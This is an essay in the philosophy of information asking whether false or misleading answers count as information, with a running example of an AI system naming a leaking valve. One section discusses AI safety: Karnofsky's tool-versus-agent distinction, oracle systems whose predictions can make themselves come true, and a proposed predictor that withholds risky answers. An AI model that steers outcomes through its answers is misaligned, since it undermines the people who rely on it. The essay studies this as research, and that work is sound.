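# Whether False and Misleading Answers Carry Information

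## What is being asked when a false answer is said to carry information?

Semantic information is the information a message carries because of what it means, as distinct from the physical signal that delivers it. Philosophers disagree about whether it has to be true. If an editor prints the wrong date for an election, readers have received bad information on one view and no information on another. Ordinary English allows both descriptions. Some formal theories likewise assign no information to a false message, while others assign it as much as a true one and sometimes more.

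Suppose an engineer looks after eight valves and knows that exactly one leaks. Three yes-or-no facts identify each valve: whether it is on the north or south side of the plant, the upper or lower level, and the hot or cold line. The engineer has no reason to suspect one valve more than another, so each starts with a probability of one in eight. The leak is in the north, upper, hot valve. The engineer asks an AI system which valve leaks, and the system might give any of these six answers.

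| | Answer | How it compares with the facts | Valves that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "North, upper, hot" | Exact and true | 1 |
| B | "North, upper, cold" | One error | 1 |
| C | "South, lower, cold" | Wrong throughout | 1 |
| D | "On the north side" | True but vague | 4 |
| E | "North, not north, upper" | A contradiction, false wherever the leak is | 0 |
| F | "One of the eight" | A tautology, true wherever the leak is | 8 |

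There is no single answer to which of these carry information, because the word can refer to whether a message is information at all, how much it contains, or what it does to the person who receives it. B is false, so some philosophers deny that it is information. But it is exactly as specific as the correct answer, and an engineer who believes it will shut the wrong valve on the right side of the plant and at the right level.

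### Whether an answer is information

Definitions of information usually start from data. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines a datum as a difference, or lack of uniformity, within some context. A black dot on a white sheet is a datum, and the white sheet is as much a part of it as the dot. Data are well-formed when they follow the rules of some language or code. When they also have a meaning in that language or code, they make up semantic content, which is the meaning of a message, whether or not it is true. Semantic content can be non-verbal, as when a red light on a dashboard means that the battery is flat. It can also be an instruction, such as "Shut the north valve", which is neither true nor false. The dispute about truth concerns only factual content.

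An older term for factual content is "proposition", meaning what a declarative sentence expresses. "North, upper, hot" and "hot, upper, north" are different strings that express the same proposition. Each of the system's six answers expresses a proposition if we read it as short for a statement of where the leak is.

The veridicality thesis is the claim that only true content can be information. Accounts that accept it are called veridical. Those that reject it, and so allow false content to be information, are called non-veridical or alethically neutral, after the Greek word for truth. The Informational Turn's *Information and Truth*, a blog post in favour of the thesis, illustrates it with two sentences, "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Venice is the capital of Italy". Both are meaningful and well-formed, but under the thesis only the sentence about Rome is information.

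Neither position settles all six answers. Under the thesis, A and D are information and B, C and E are not. F is a tautology and therefore true, so a defender who wants to exclude tautologies needs a further condition. Most opponents of the thesis also refuse to count contradictions and tautologies as information, according to The Informational Turn. Both camps can agree to call B and C misinformation, which is false or misleading content whatever the intention behind it, and to reserve "disinformation" for misleading content that is meant to mislead or has that function. They disagree about whether misinformation is a kind of information. Fred Dretske made truth part of his definition of information, and Floridi has argued for that condition at length.

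### How much it contains

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed the first detailed theory of semantic information. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), they wanted to state both what information a message has supplied and how much. In their final definition, the information in a sentence is the class of possibilities that the sentence rules out, and the amount is a number attached to that class. They thought the common feeling that a tautology must have empty information came from confusing the two, and that people really have in mind that the amount is zero.

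To get a number, they began with complete descriptions of how things might be. Their own example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no facts and so 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman leaves the third person open, and holds in 4 of the 64. The logical probability of a statement is the share of possible states in which it is true, when all states have equal weight, so here it is 4/64, or one in sixteen. (Carnap and Bar-Hillel's own definition is looser. It permits unequal weights so long as they treat all individuals and all properties alike, among other conditions.)

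The valves have eight possible states. A, B and C each have a logical probability of 1/8, D has 1/2, E has 0 and F has 1. These figures don't depend on where the leak is, and the exact truth has the same figure as the answer that is wrong throughout. The figures match the engineer's own starting odds only because the engineer begins with no suspicions. An engineer who knew that hot valves leak more often would give A a higher probability than B, but their logical probabilities would still be equal.

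Information is usually measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If a leak is equally likely to be at any of eight valves, learning which side of the plant it is on cuts the eight to four, which is one bit. Learning the level as well leaves two, and learning the line leaves one, so it takes three bits to single out a valve (log₂ 8 = 3). More generally, an outcome with probability p gives −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss gives one bit, and the roll of a fair die gives about 2.58.

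The word "bit" entered the literature with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which deliberately leaves out meaning and truth. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) addresses the problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another, and calls the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The designer of a telegraph line does not know which message will come next, so the line has to handle every message in the set, and the load on it depends on how many messages there are and how often each one occurs. Shannon's measure, the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, gives the average number of bits per message from a source that sends message i with probability pᵢ. An AI system that named each of the eight valves equally often would produce three bits per answer on this measure even if every answer were wrong, while one that always replied "one of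 the eight" would produce zero. Weaver wrote in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message loaded with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be equivalent as regards information in this sense. We therefore cannot tell from entropy by itself whether a false answer is information.

A false statement can also be more informative than a true one. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "There will be between 100 and 200 people" is true, but the false statement is more informative on any natural understanding of the word. A caterer who relies on it cooks one dinner too many, while one who relies on the true statement might cook a hundred too few. A defender of the veridicality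 thesis can accept this if they treat informativeness, which is a matter of degree, as separate from being information, as Floridi does.

A near miss is not always more useful than a vague truth. Guest numbers lie on a scale, so 201 is almost as good as 200. But the cold valve is no substitute for the hot one, so an engineer who hears B may well be worse off than one who hears D and checks four valves.

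### What it does to the person who reads it

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory covers the information in a sentence and deliberately leaves out both what the sender meant to convey and what a receiver actually got from it. They suggested thinking of their measure as describing an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. For such a receiver, "17 × 19 = 323" contains no information. They granted that in some other sense the amount might be rather high for some people. They also thought an account of what receivers obtain was very important, but they did not offer one.

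In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Warren Weaver distinguishes three levels of communication problem. The technical level concerns the accurate transmission of symbols, the second concerns meaning, and the third concerns the effect of a message on human behaviour. Shannon's mathematics belongs to the technical level.

A message's effects do not follow reliably from whether it is true or how much information it carries. In June 1944 the BBC broadcast two lines of a poem by Verlaine as a coded signal that the invasion of France was coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that German intelligence knew the code, intercepted this true signal and notified Berlin, but the high command still failed to alert the army in Normandy. In another example from the same entry, a driver with a flat battery tells the mechanic that her husband left the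 lights on, when she did it herself. The mechanic believes the lie and still gives good advice about jump leads.

### Systems that only answer questions

This last sense of "information" matters for a long-running argument about AI safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI "tools" from AI "agents". Both work out which action would score best by some standard. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the result for a person to consider, use or discard, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky argued that tools are much safer because they supply information and leave the action to a human.

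People act on the answers they read, and this can change the outcome being predicted. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which discusses AI systems confined to answering questions ("oracles"), gives the example of an oracle predicting that a stock will rise, which leads investors to buy it and pushes up the price. According to the paper, the worst questions to ask are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. A question passes the paper's test if the answer that would be best if the oracle produced no output is also the best answer when people will read it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that limited influence on the world was supposed to be one of the main safety benefits of question-answering systems, but that their influence may be less limited than people had assumed.

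In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They concede that its answers would still affect the world by informing its users' decisions. In a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honest prediction from prediction that aims to bring about some outcome. They would train their system so that the consequences of its answers never count as a reward.

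That addresses the worry about why the system gives the answers it gives, but not how much those answers influence people. A forecaster with no stake in an election can still shift votes by publishing a forecast. The 2026 design makes some allowance for this with a separate check, which compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer if the first exceeds the second by too much.

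The claim that a system merely provides information is partly a claim about its readers. Testing it requires an influence measure, which is a number for how much an answer changes what a reader believes or does, compared with receiving no answer. Such a measure is needed in practice because most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people who got no feedback kept being swayed by an assistant that was wrong every time.

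In the engineer's case, F leaves the probability for each valve at one in eight, just as silence would. If the engineer believes A, the probability for the north, upper, hot valve rises from one in eight to near certainty. Believing C just as firmly does the same for the south, lower, cold valve.

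## Why does Dretske hold that a false answer carries no information?

The American philosopher Fred Dretske would say that an engineer who believes answer C has received a meaningful sentence and formed a belief, but has not received the information that the south, lower, cold valve leaks, because no such information exists. He developed this view in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which uses Shannon's theory of communication to explain what knowledge is.

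### The definition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the book's definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

- P(s is F | r and k) = 1
- P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the thing in question, F is a property it might have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The vertical bar means "given". So the signal and k together must make it certain that s is F, and k alone must leave some doubt.

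In this example, the system gives answer B, "North, upper, cold", when the hot valve is the one that leaks. B carries the information that the cold valve leaks only if the probability that the cold valve leaks, given that the system has produced B, is 1. The system could then not produce B unless the cold valve leaked. But it has just produced B when the cold valve was not leaking, so the probability is below 1, the first condition fails, and B does not carry the information it asserts. The same reasoning applies to every false answer, however specific, so Dretske needs no separate condition about truth.

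This works only if the probabilities are facts about how the system's answers depend on the valves. If they were the engineer's degrees of confidence, an engineer who trusted the system completely would give the cold valve a probability of 1, and the false answer would count as carrying information. Dretske assumed objective probabilities in 1981. In a later essay, *Epistemology and Information*, he says the formal machinery works almost unchanged with subjective ones, but he thinks the consequences for the theory of knowledge would be worse. The dependence must also be lawful rather than a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature of another, even if both rooms are at 72°F, because it would show the same reading if the other room were colder.

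The reference to k explains why the same answer can inform one person and not another. An engineer who has already found the leak gets no information from A. One who has ruled out all but two valves, one on each side of the plant, can learn from "On the north side" exactly which valve leaks. F carries no information for any engineer who knows that one of the eight leaks, because k alone gives it a probability of 1. E carries none either, because no signal can make a contradiction certain. Whether the remaining two, A and D, carry the information they assert depends on the system that produced them.

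A false answer can still carry information about something else. Dretske notes that when Herman says he won't come to a party, his words may carry the information that he speaks English, although they don't mean that. Likewise, if the AI system confuses hot and cold lines but never gets the side or the level wrong, B carries the information that the leak is on the upper level of the north side. And if the system always names the valve that differs from the leaking one in all three respects, C carries the information that the north, upper, hot valve leaks. An engineer who didn't know about this fault couldn't use that information.

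### Information as what knowledge needs

The definition is part of Dretske's theory of knowledge, which holds that to know that s is F is to have a belief caused by the information that s is F. He gives the example of a friend who has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been at the door, you don't know it, even though you are right.

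This was meant to replace the older definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which Edmund Gettier had challenged in 1963 with cases of justified beliefs that are true only by luck. The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* recounts one of them. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet it isn't knowledge. Dretske can explain why, since nothing Smith has learned makes the conclusion certain. A person can be justified in believing something false but cannot have the information that it is true. If Dretske allowed false information, beliefs like Smith's could again count as knowledge.

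A true answer can also carry no information. If a clock stops at 6:30 p.m. and someone looks at it at 6:30 p.m. the next day, the reading is correct. But The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* puts the probability that it is 6:30 p.m., given the reading, at 1 in 1,440, because a day has 1,440 minutes. In *The Metaphysics of Information*, Dretske remarks that he could state as many truths about quantum electrodynamics as any expert by asserting every proposition on the subject along with its negation. Half of what he said would be true, but nobody would learn any physics from it. By the same standard, A carries no information about the leak if the AI system picked a valve at random and happened to be right.

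Dretske also appeals to ordinary usage. If a clerk at an information booth wrongly says that an Austrian town is 400 miles north of Vienna, a traveller can fairly complain, and the clerk can't reply that the traveller asked only for information and not for *true* information. Dretske doesn't treat the phrase "false information" as a counterexample, because he argues that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Floridi later developed this comparison.

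A critic might object that the information booth example doesn't settle much, because a traveller who asks for directions also wants correct ones, and wrong directions are still directions. Dretske's argument from knowledge is better, but it applies only to the sense of "information" that knowledge involves. According to Gökel's *The Trouble of Misrepresentation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account* (2018), Dretske treats this as the ordinary or "nuclear" sense of the word in his 1981 book. He accepts that computer scientists use the word for anything in a database, true or false, and that they may be right to ignore the difference for some purposes, and denies only that a science of knowledge can ignore it.

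### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gives several reasons why information must be certain, not just true and at least 0.9 probable. The simplest concerns combining two pieces of information. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and an answer gave a probability of 0.91 that the leak is on the north side and 0.91 that it is on the upper level. Each passes the threshold, but if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is about 0.83, which doesn't. The answer would carry the information that the leak is on the north side and the information that it is on the upper level, but not the information that it is on the upper level of the north side.

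Dretske's next reason is the xerox principle, on which if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, the sound in a hallway carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. He thinks information could not flow without this principle, just as photocopying would be pointless if a perfect copy of a perfect copy lost the text.

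The principle holds for a chain of any length if the probability at every link must be 1, but it soon fails if the threshold is 0.9. Suppose a message passes through several independent links, each of which is right 95% of the time. The chance that every link has been right falls to about 90% after two links, 86% after three and 60% after ten. (The final message can be right slightly more often than this, because two errors might occasionally cancel out.) Each link is above the threshold, so it would count as passing on information to the next, but the person at the end would not have that information. An answer from an AI system can easily depend on such a chain, with a sensor feeding a log, someone summarising the log, and the system reading the summary.

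Dretske's remaining reason is that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that a ball drawn at random is red just from knowing what is in the bag. The same is true at higher odds. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose, but a ticket holder doesn't know before the draw that theirs will.

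### An adviser who is usually right

Dretske's demand for certainty is awkward because advisers make mistakes. Suppose the AI system names the right valve 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven valves. When it gives answer A, the probability that the north, upper, hot valve leaks is 0.95. Even if answer A is true and the engineer who acts on it fixes the leak, on Dretske's definition the answer does not carry the information that this valve leaks, because the probability is less than 1.

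Dretske works through a case with almost the same structure. Eight employees draw lots to decide who will do an unpleasant job, and send their employer a memo naming the person chosen. With eight equally likely outcomes, the choice generates 3 bits. The amount that reaches the employer on average is

I_t = I_g − E

where I_g is the amount generated and E, the equivocation, is the average uncertainty that remains about the choice once the employer has read the memo. I_t is also called mutual information. If memos are always accurate, E is 0 and all 3 bits arrive. If the messenger loses the memo and writes down a name at random, E is 3 and nothing arrives, even if the name happens to be right.

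Now suppose the employees agree to write "Herman" if Barbara is chosen, to protect her delicate health. A quarter of all memos will then read "Herman", and each leaves the employer with 1 bit of uncertainty, since Herman and Barbara are equally likely to have been chosen. E is therefore 0.25, and the employer receives 2.75 bits on average. A memo that reads "Herman" doesn't carry the information that Herman was chosen, but one that reads "Nancy" still shows that Nancy was, because the employees write her name only when she is chosen.

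In 1981 Dretske held that the "Nancy" memo does carry the information, because the equivocation of the particular signal matters, not the average over all signals. Suppose the AI system's only fault is that, when the south, lower, cold valve leaks, it names the south, lower, hot valve in 40% of cases. It is still right 95% of the time overall. When it names the south, lower, hot valve, the probability that this valve leaks is only about 71%. Its other answers are completely reliable, so they do carry the information that the named valve leaks. A 95% success rate therefore rules out information only for the answers that the system sometimes gives falsely.

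Some philosophers are stricter, and would say that nobody should trust a channel that sometimes misleads. Dretske illustrates their view with a meter that is perfectly reliable below 100 and erratic above it. A user who doesn't know this reads "84" and believes it, but would have believed "104" just as readily. In the later essay, Dretske declines to say whether this user knows that the value is 84. He treats the question as a choice about which signals make up the channel, and he doubts that we can use communication theory to make that choice.

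### Errors that never go away

The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought the demand for probability 1 was a mistake, though not one that ruined Dretske's whole project. In *Probability and information*, a comment published alongside Dretske's 1983 summary, he points out that people constantly use "information" for things that are only probable. A lawyer's office may not know where the lawyer is on holiday, but may have information about the travel plans that makes the East Coast very likely. In science, too, a Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment using one conveys no information.

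Suppes was not troubled by Dretske's arguments about combinations and chains either. Two fairly reliable claims are less reliable when taken together, and most of us already treat them that way. Information decays as it passes from person to person, which is "exactly what we expect in the real world". If Suppes is right, the 60% figure for ten links describes an ordinary loss of quality that a theory should measure.

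Dretske foresaw part of this worry. A voltmeter's spring could weaken or break, and a prankster could tamper with the wires, but engineers who describe the meter as a noise-free channel treat the spring and wiring as fixed. Dretske calls these fixed circumstances channel conditions and gives departures from them a probability of zero. Philosophers call the excluded possibilities "irrelevant alternatives". If we counted every logical possibility, he argues, everything would be noise, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if we counted the dust and air molecules. He admits that what we hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but he says the same of our ordinary talk of knowledge.

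But an unlikely alternative can still be relevant. If Jimmy has a twin called Johnny who rarely comes home this early, seeing someone who looks like Jimmy walk in may still fail to carry the information that it is Jimmy. The defence therefore works much better against far-fetched doubts than against Suppes, who has in mind errors that occur regularly and persist whatever the experimenter does. Dretske could say that a pressure gauge carries only the information that the pressure lies within a certain range, but the usual models of random error put no limit on the error's size, so no finite range has a probability of exactly 1. If an AI system is known to err 5% of the time, the possibility of error is likewise hard to dismiss as irrelevant.

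The demand for certainty also creates a problem for Dretske's reply to scepticism. Dretske held that a person can know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a cleverly painted mule. But Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, shows that if the sight of the animal gives "zebra" a probability of 1, it must also give "not a painted mule" a probability of 1, because the first entails the second. Jäger adds that Dretske takes sceptical possibilities too seriously to treat "not a painted mule" as certain beforehand. The sight then meets both conditions of the definition, so it carries information that Dretske thought it could not carry.

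Dretske might answer that the probability of painted mules was zero from the start, so seeing the animal adds no information about them. That would restore consistency, but it would also mean that a signal never carries the information that its own channel is working properly. An engineer who relies on answer A assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensors.

### Replacing probability with a "what if"

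Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin tried to keep the truth requirement without the probabilities. As Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, describe their 2006 proposal, a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal would not have occurred had it not been so. Answer A passes if the system would not have named the north, upper, hot valve had that valve been sound. B fails, because the cold valve *is* sound and the system named it anyway. (The proposal excludes necessary truths, since a condition that begins "if 2 + 2 were not 4" would otherwise be satisfied trivially by every signal.)

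Demir and Scarantino each criticized the proposal in 2008, and Cohen and Meskin replied the same year. One objection is that some signals plainly transmit information but fail the test. Suppose a peanut is under one of three shells. A player lifts the first shell and then the second, finds both empty, and so learns that the peanut is under the third. If the peanut had not been under the third shell, it would not necessarily have been under the second, because it could have been under the first. The empty second shell therefore fails the test, even though seeing it allowed the player to work out where the peanut was. Dretske's definition handles this case because k includes what the player saw under the first shell. A defender of the counterfactual test could treat both liftings as a single signal, as The Informational Turn suggests doing to remove k from Dretske's definition. The combined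 signal passes the test, because the first two shells would not both have been empty unless the peanut was under the third.

### Information about a thing and information that it is so

Dretske's position is less extreme than his demand for certainty suggests. Scarantino and Piccinini point out that his 1981 book distinguishes information *about* s, which comes in degrees, from the information *that* s is F, which a signal either carries or doesn't. The lawyer's office can have information about where the lawyer is without having the information that the lawyer is in New York.

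The AI system that is right 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, supplies a great deal of information about the leak, even though none of its answers carries the information that a particular valve leaks. Its equivocation is about 0.43 bits, so on average its answers supply about 2.57 of the 3 bits needed to identify the leaking valve.

Scarantino and Piccinini agree with Dretske that a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. They reject the veridicality thesis for information about something being so, which they think requires only that the signal make it more probable. In their view, a doorbell rung by a child who has run away still carries information about there being a visitor, because visitors are the usual cause of ringing. A false answer from a mostly reliable system can carry information in the same way.

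Scarantino and Piccinini disagree with Dretske more directly about sentences. A sentence has its content by convention rather than through a physical connection like a doorbell's. They count that content as information even when it is false, whereas Dretske calls it meaning.

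## Is false information a kind of information?

Dretske could leave the content of sentences out of his theory because he called it meaning. Floridi applies the truth condition directly to that content. In *From Data to Semantic Information* (2003), he starts from the definition then standard in database design, information management and similar fields. It counts all semantic content, meaning any well-formed and meaningful data, as information. Floridi adds that the data must also be truthful. He prefers "truthful" to "true" because information need not be in words, and a map is truthful rather than true.

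Of the system's six answers, only A, D and the tautology F meet these conditions. Floridi wants to exclude F too, because nobody learns anything from a tautology.

Floridi requires only that content be true, while Dretske requires a signal to make it certain that something is so. If the AI system picks a valve at random and happens to produce A, the engineer has information in Floridi's sense but not in Dretske's. Floridi also distinguishes being informed from knowing. A student who can recite a theorem but doesn't understand why it holds is informed of it without knowing it. If the theorem is wrong, the student is misinformed.

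*In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (Floridi, 2007) states the thesis as the principle that if someone is informed that p, then p is true. Knowing that p also requires p to be true, while believing it does not, so the question is whether being informed is more like knowing or believing. Floridi limits the principle to factual content that people use to find out about the world, and grants that other concepts of information do not require truth.

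### False policemen and false propositions

Floridi's first argument is about the word "false". Some adjectives add a separate fact about a thing, so a male constable is male and is a constable. Others make sense only together with the noun. A good constable is good at police work but may be a bad person. The philosopher Peter Geach called "male" predicative here and "good" attributive. Floridi adds that some attributive adjectives mean the noun doesn't apply. For example, a false constable is not a constable, and a forged banknote is not a banknote.

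Floridi therefore tests whether a phrase can be split into two correct statements. "False proposition" can, because "the earth has two moons" is a proposition and is false. "Digital information" can too. But Floridi thinks it would be a mistake to say that "the earth has two moons" is information about the number of moons and is also false. He concludes that "false information" works like "false constable".

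Scarantino and Piccinini reply that this begs the question. The phrase fails the test only for someone who already thinks "the earth has two moons" isn't information. They think it is information, so for them the phrase splits. The Informational Turn's *False Information* calls this a fair point, even though the blog supports the thesis.

"False" often doesn't cancel the noun it modifies, which weakens the comparison. Floridi himself mentions false teeth, which are still teeth, and false impressions, which are still impressions. Lundgren, in *Does Semantic Information Need to Be Truthful?* (2019), argues that even some of Floridi's examples of cancelling fail, including "false alarm". If a fire alarm rings when there is no fire, the correct answer to "Did the alarm go off?" is still yes. A false signature is arguably still a signature, because we couldn't accuse someone of falsifying one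 if they had signed nothing.

### Witnesses, forecasts and physics

Lundgren also offers cases in which people seem willing to call something information without knowing whether it is true. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other in court. On a veridical account, the jury has to work out which testimony is information. Lundgren thinks it more natural to say that the jury has information from both witnesses and must work out which of them is right. Likewise, if information must be true, we have to wait until tomorrow to find out whether today's weather forecast was information.

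These cases are weaker than they look. There is nothing odd about not yet knowing whether a banknote is genuine, and a defender of the thesis can say the same about information. Scarantino and Piccinini make this point against James Fetzer, though they too reject the thesis. Fetzer offered "There is life elsewhere in the universe" as a counterexample because we may never find out whether it is true. They answer that, under the thesis, the sentence is information if there is such life, whether or not anybody knows. Lundgren's cases do show that people call testimony and forecasts "information" before checking them, so in those contexts they aren't using the word in Floridi's sense.

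His example from physics is harder to answer. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but physicists and engineers who know this still rely on it. A veridical account seems to imply that Einstein showed that it isn't information. A defender might say that Newton's theory is truthful enough for most purposes, just as a flat map is truthful enough despite its distortions. But then the same theory would be information for a bridge builder and not for someone designing a satellite navigation system. Lundgren finds this confusing and thinks we should call the theory information that is false but close to the truth.

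Floridi usually handles useful falsehoods by looking for a truth inside them or among their consequences. B contains the truths that the leak is on the north side and on the upper level, and he would count only those as information. Even C entails the truth that the south, lower, hot valve is sound. In *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, de Medeiros (2026) argues that this approach doesn't work for idealised models such as the ideal gas or the frictionless plane. The ideal gas model is false of every actual gas, and physicists use the whole of it to make predictions, so there is no true part to extract. A defender could reply that the information is the true statement that real gases behave as the model predicts, within some margin of error. That seems right, and Floridi does say that a falsehood with known margins of error can be more useful than a vague truth. But he would then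 have to say that only the statement about the model's accuracy is information, and not the model itself.

### The rewritten manuscript

Floridi's other argument is about how information can be lost. He imagines that the last manuscript of an ancient work correctly records that Sextus Empiricus died in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Rome. A fire could destroy this information, and so could a copyist who scrambled the letters. Floridi thinks a copyist could also destroy it by writing instead that Sextus Empiricus was alive in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. He argues that if false content is information, this manuscript has lost none. Scarantino and Piccinini retell the story with a chemistry manuscript in which someone negates every sentence, so that it now reads "Water is not H₂O" and "Gold's atomic number is not 79".

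The 2007 paper turns this into a step-by-step argument. Floridi writes H for the amount of information and relies on four principles:

- No piece of information has a negative H.
- Two different pieces of information together have the sum of their separate amounts.
- A proposition with probability 1 has an H of zero.
- Anything with an H of zero is not information.

Floridi begins by supposing that every proposition is information. He then excludes tautologies, because they have a probability of 1, and contradictions, because they would otherwise count as the most informative statements. The remaining propositions could be either true or false, and by the second principle each new one adds to the total. A database would then keep gaining information even if every second entry negated the one before it, but Floridi thinks such a database should lose information. Someone who receives "north"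 and then "not north", and can't tell which source to trust, is left with "north or not north", which carries no information. So he also rules out inconsistent collections.

None of these steps excludes the copyist's version of the manuscript, because it is consistent and as specific as the original. Floridi finds this unacceptable, so his veridicality thesis also excludes falsehoods, leaving only propositions that are true but could have been false.

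Floridi's principle about adding amounts is wrong as he states it. Demir (2014), in *Taking stock*, and Lundgren both object to it. In the valve example, "on the north side" is worth one bit, and "on the north side and the upper level" is worth two. They are different, so by Floridi's principle they should be worth three bits together. But an engineer who hears both still has two valves to choose between, and so has received only two bits. Amounts add up when the pieces are independent, and "north" and "not north" are not. An opponent of the thesis therefore needn't accept that the information in the self-contradicting database grows for ever.

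That still leaves the copyist. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that "loss of information" can refer to three different things:

- **Quantity:** the total amount in the manuscript falls.
- **Content:** the manuscript no longer contains the particular information it used to.
- **Epistemic value:** what it contains is worth less to someone who wants to know the truth.

They accept that negating every sentence leaves the quantity of information unchanged, but see no problem with that. The original content is gone and its replacement is worth less, so we can say that information was lost without denying that falsehoods are information. They add a case in which someone replaces every truth in the chemistry manuscript with an equally informative truth from biology. A chemist has lost everything that mattered, although the quantity is the same and every sentence is true. The distinction between quantity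 and content explains this loss, but Floridi's truth condition doesn't.

Scarantino and Piccinini may even concede too much when they follow Floridi in assuming that a statement and its negation carry equal amounts of information. On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's approach, they usually don't. "The north, upper, hot valve leaks" carries three bits. Its negation rules out only one valve in eight, so it carries log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. "Gold's atomic number is not 79" likewise leaves every other number open. So on a non-veridical account, negating the chemistry manuscript can greatly reduce the amount of information it carries. The amount stays the same only if each falsehood is as specific as the truth it replaces, as when B replaces A.

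In Demir's own example, which is of that kind, a record states that a coin landed heads, and someone changes it to tails. Demir thinks it is absurd to expect this change to lose information, since both statements have the same amount. *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis, "Semantic Argument"*, a paper in the PhilSci archive, considers a possible reply on Floridi's behalf, that H depends partly on truth, so that a false statement has less H than an equally probable true one.

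This gives Floridi less support than he needs. Suppose a log contains the true entry "north" and someone adds the true entry "upper", each worth one bit. If a copyist changes "upper" to "lower", the total could drop from two bits to as little as one, which is what the log held before the second entry. The log is then no worse than it was with "north" alone. The total can fall below one bit only if "lower" has a negative amount. Floridi's first principle forbids negative amounts for anything that counts as information, and without them the argument gives no reason to remove falsehoods altogether.

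One version of *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis* allows that falsehoods may have negative information and erode the value of the truths stored with them. Another version rejects negative amounts and concludes that Floridi's defence has failed. It adds that he can't allow them for falsehoods alone without assuming from the start that only truths are information. H is meant to measure what the manuscript contains, which should be the same even if nobody reads it. A negative number would make sense as a description of a reader, who may be further from the truth after believing "lower".

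Lundgren instead rejects the last of the four principles, which ties being information to being informative. If we separate the two, we can say that the copyist turned informative information into uninformative information. The word "not" still does damage, but to informativeness. (Floridi allows at one point that tautologies might be information with no informativeness, which is hard to reconcile with his own principle.) Lundgren still thinks that informativeness depends on truth, and would keep "veridical semantic information" as a subtype. He and Floridi are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Both think the copyist's sentence fails to inform anyone about Sextus Empiricus, but they disagree about whether to call it information.

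### A sentence about itself

Lundgren also argues that the truth condition leads to a contradiction. Consider the sentence:

> This is not semantic information.

The sentence "This sentence is not semantic information" is well-formed and seems to be meaningful. If it is true, it meets all of Floridi's conditions and is semantic information, which makes it false. If it is false, it fails the truth condition and isn't semantic information, which makes it true. There is no paradox on a non-veridical account, which allows information to be false, because the sentence is then false information. According to de Medeiros, Ferguson developed a similar paradox in 2015 but did not treat it as a decisive refutation.

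A defender might say that the sentence is meaningless. Lundgren replies that "This sentence consists of seven words" also refers to itself and is false (it has six), yet is easy to understand. He then offers a harder case: "This sentence is either not information and meaningful, or else it is not meaningful." If the defender calls this one meaningless too, its second half is correct, so the sentence is true. The defender then has to accept a true but meaningless sentence, which doesn't fit Floridi's definition, where truthfulness is a property of meaningful data.

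Defenders of the veridicality thesis could also forbid sentences about their own status as information, much as the logician Alfred Tarski kept talk about truth in a separate language from the sentences it describes. Lundgren objects that this would exclude many ordinary sentences, and that nobody could state the thesis in the language it is about. He grants that none of this conclusively refutes the thesis, but he thinks every way of avoiding the problem has a drawback.

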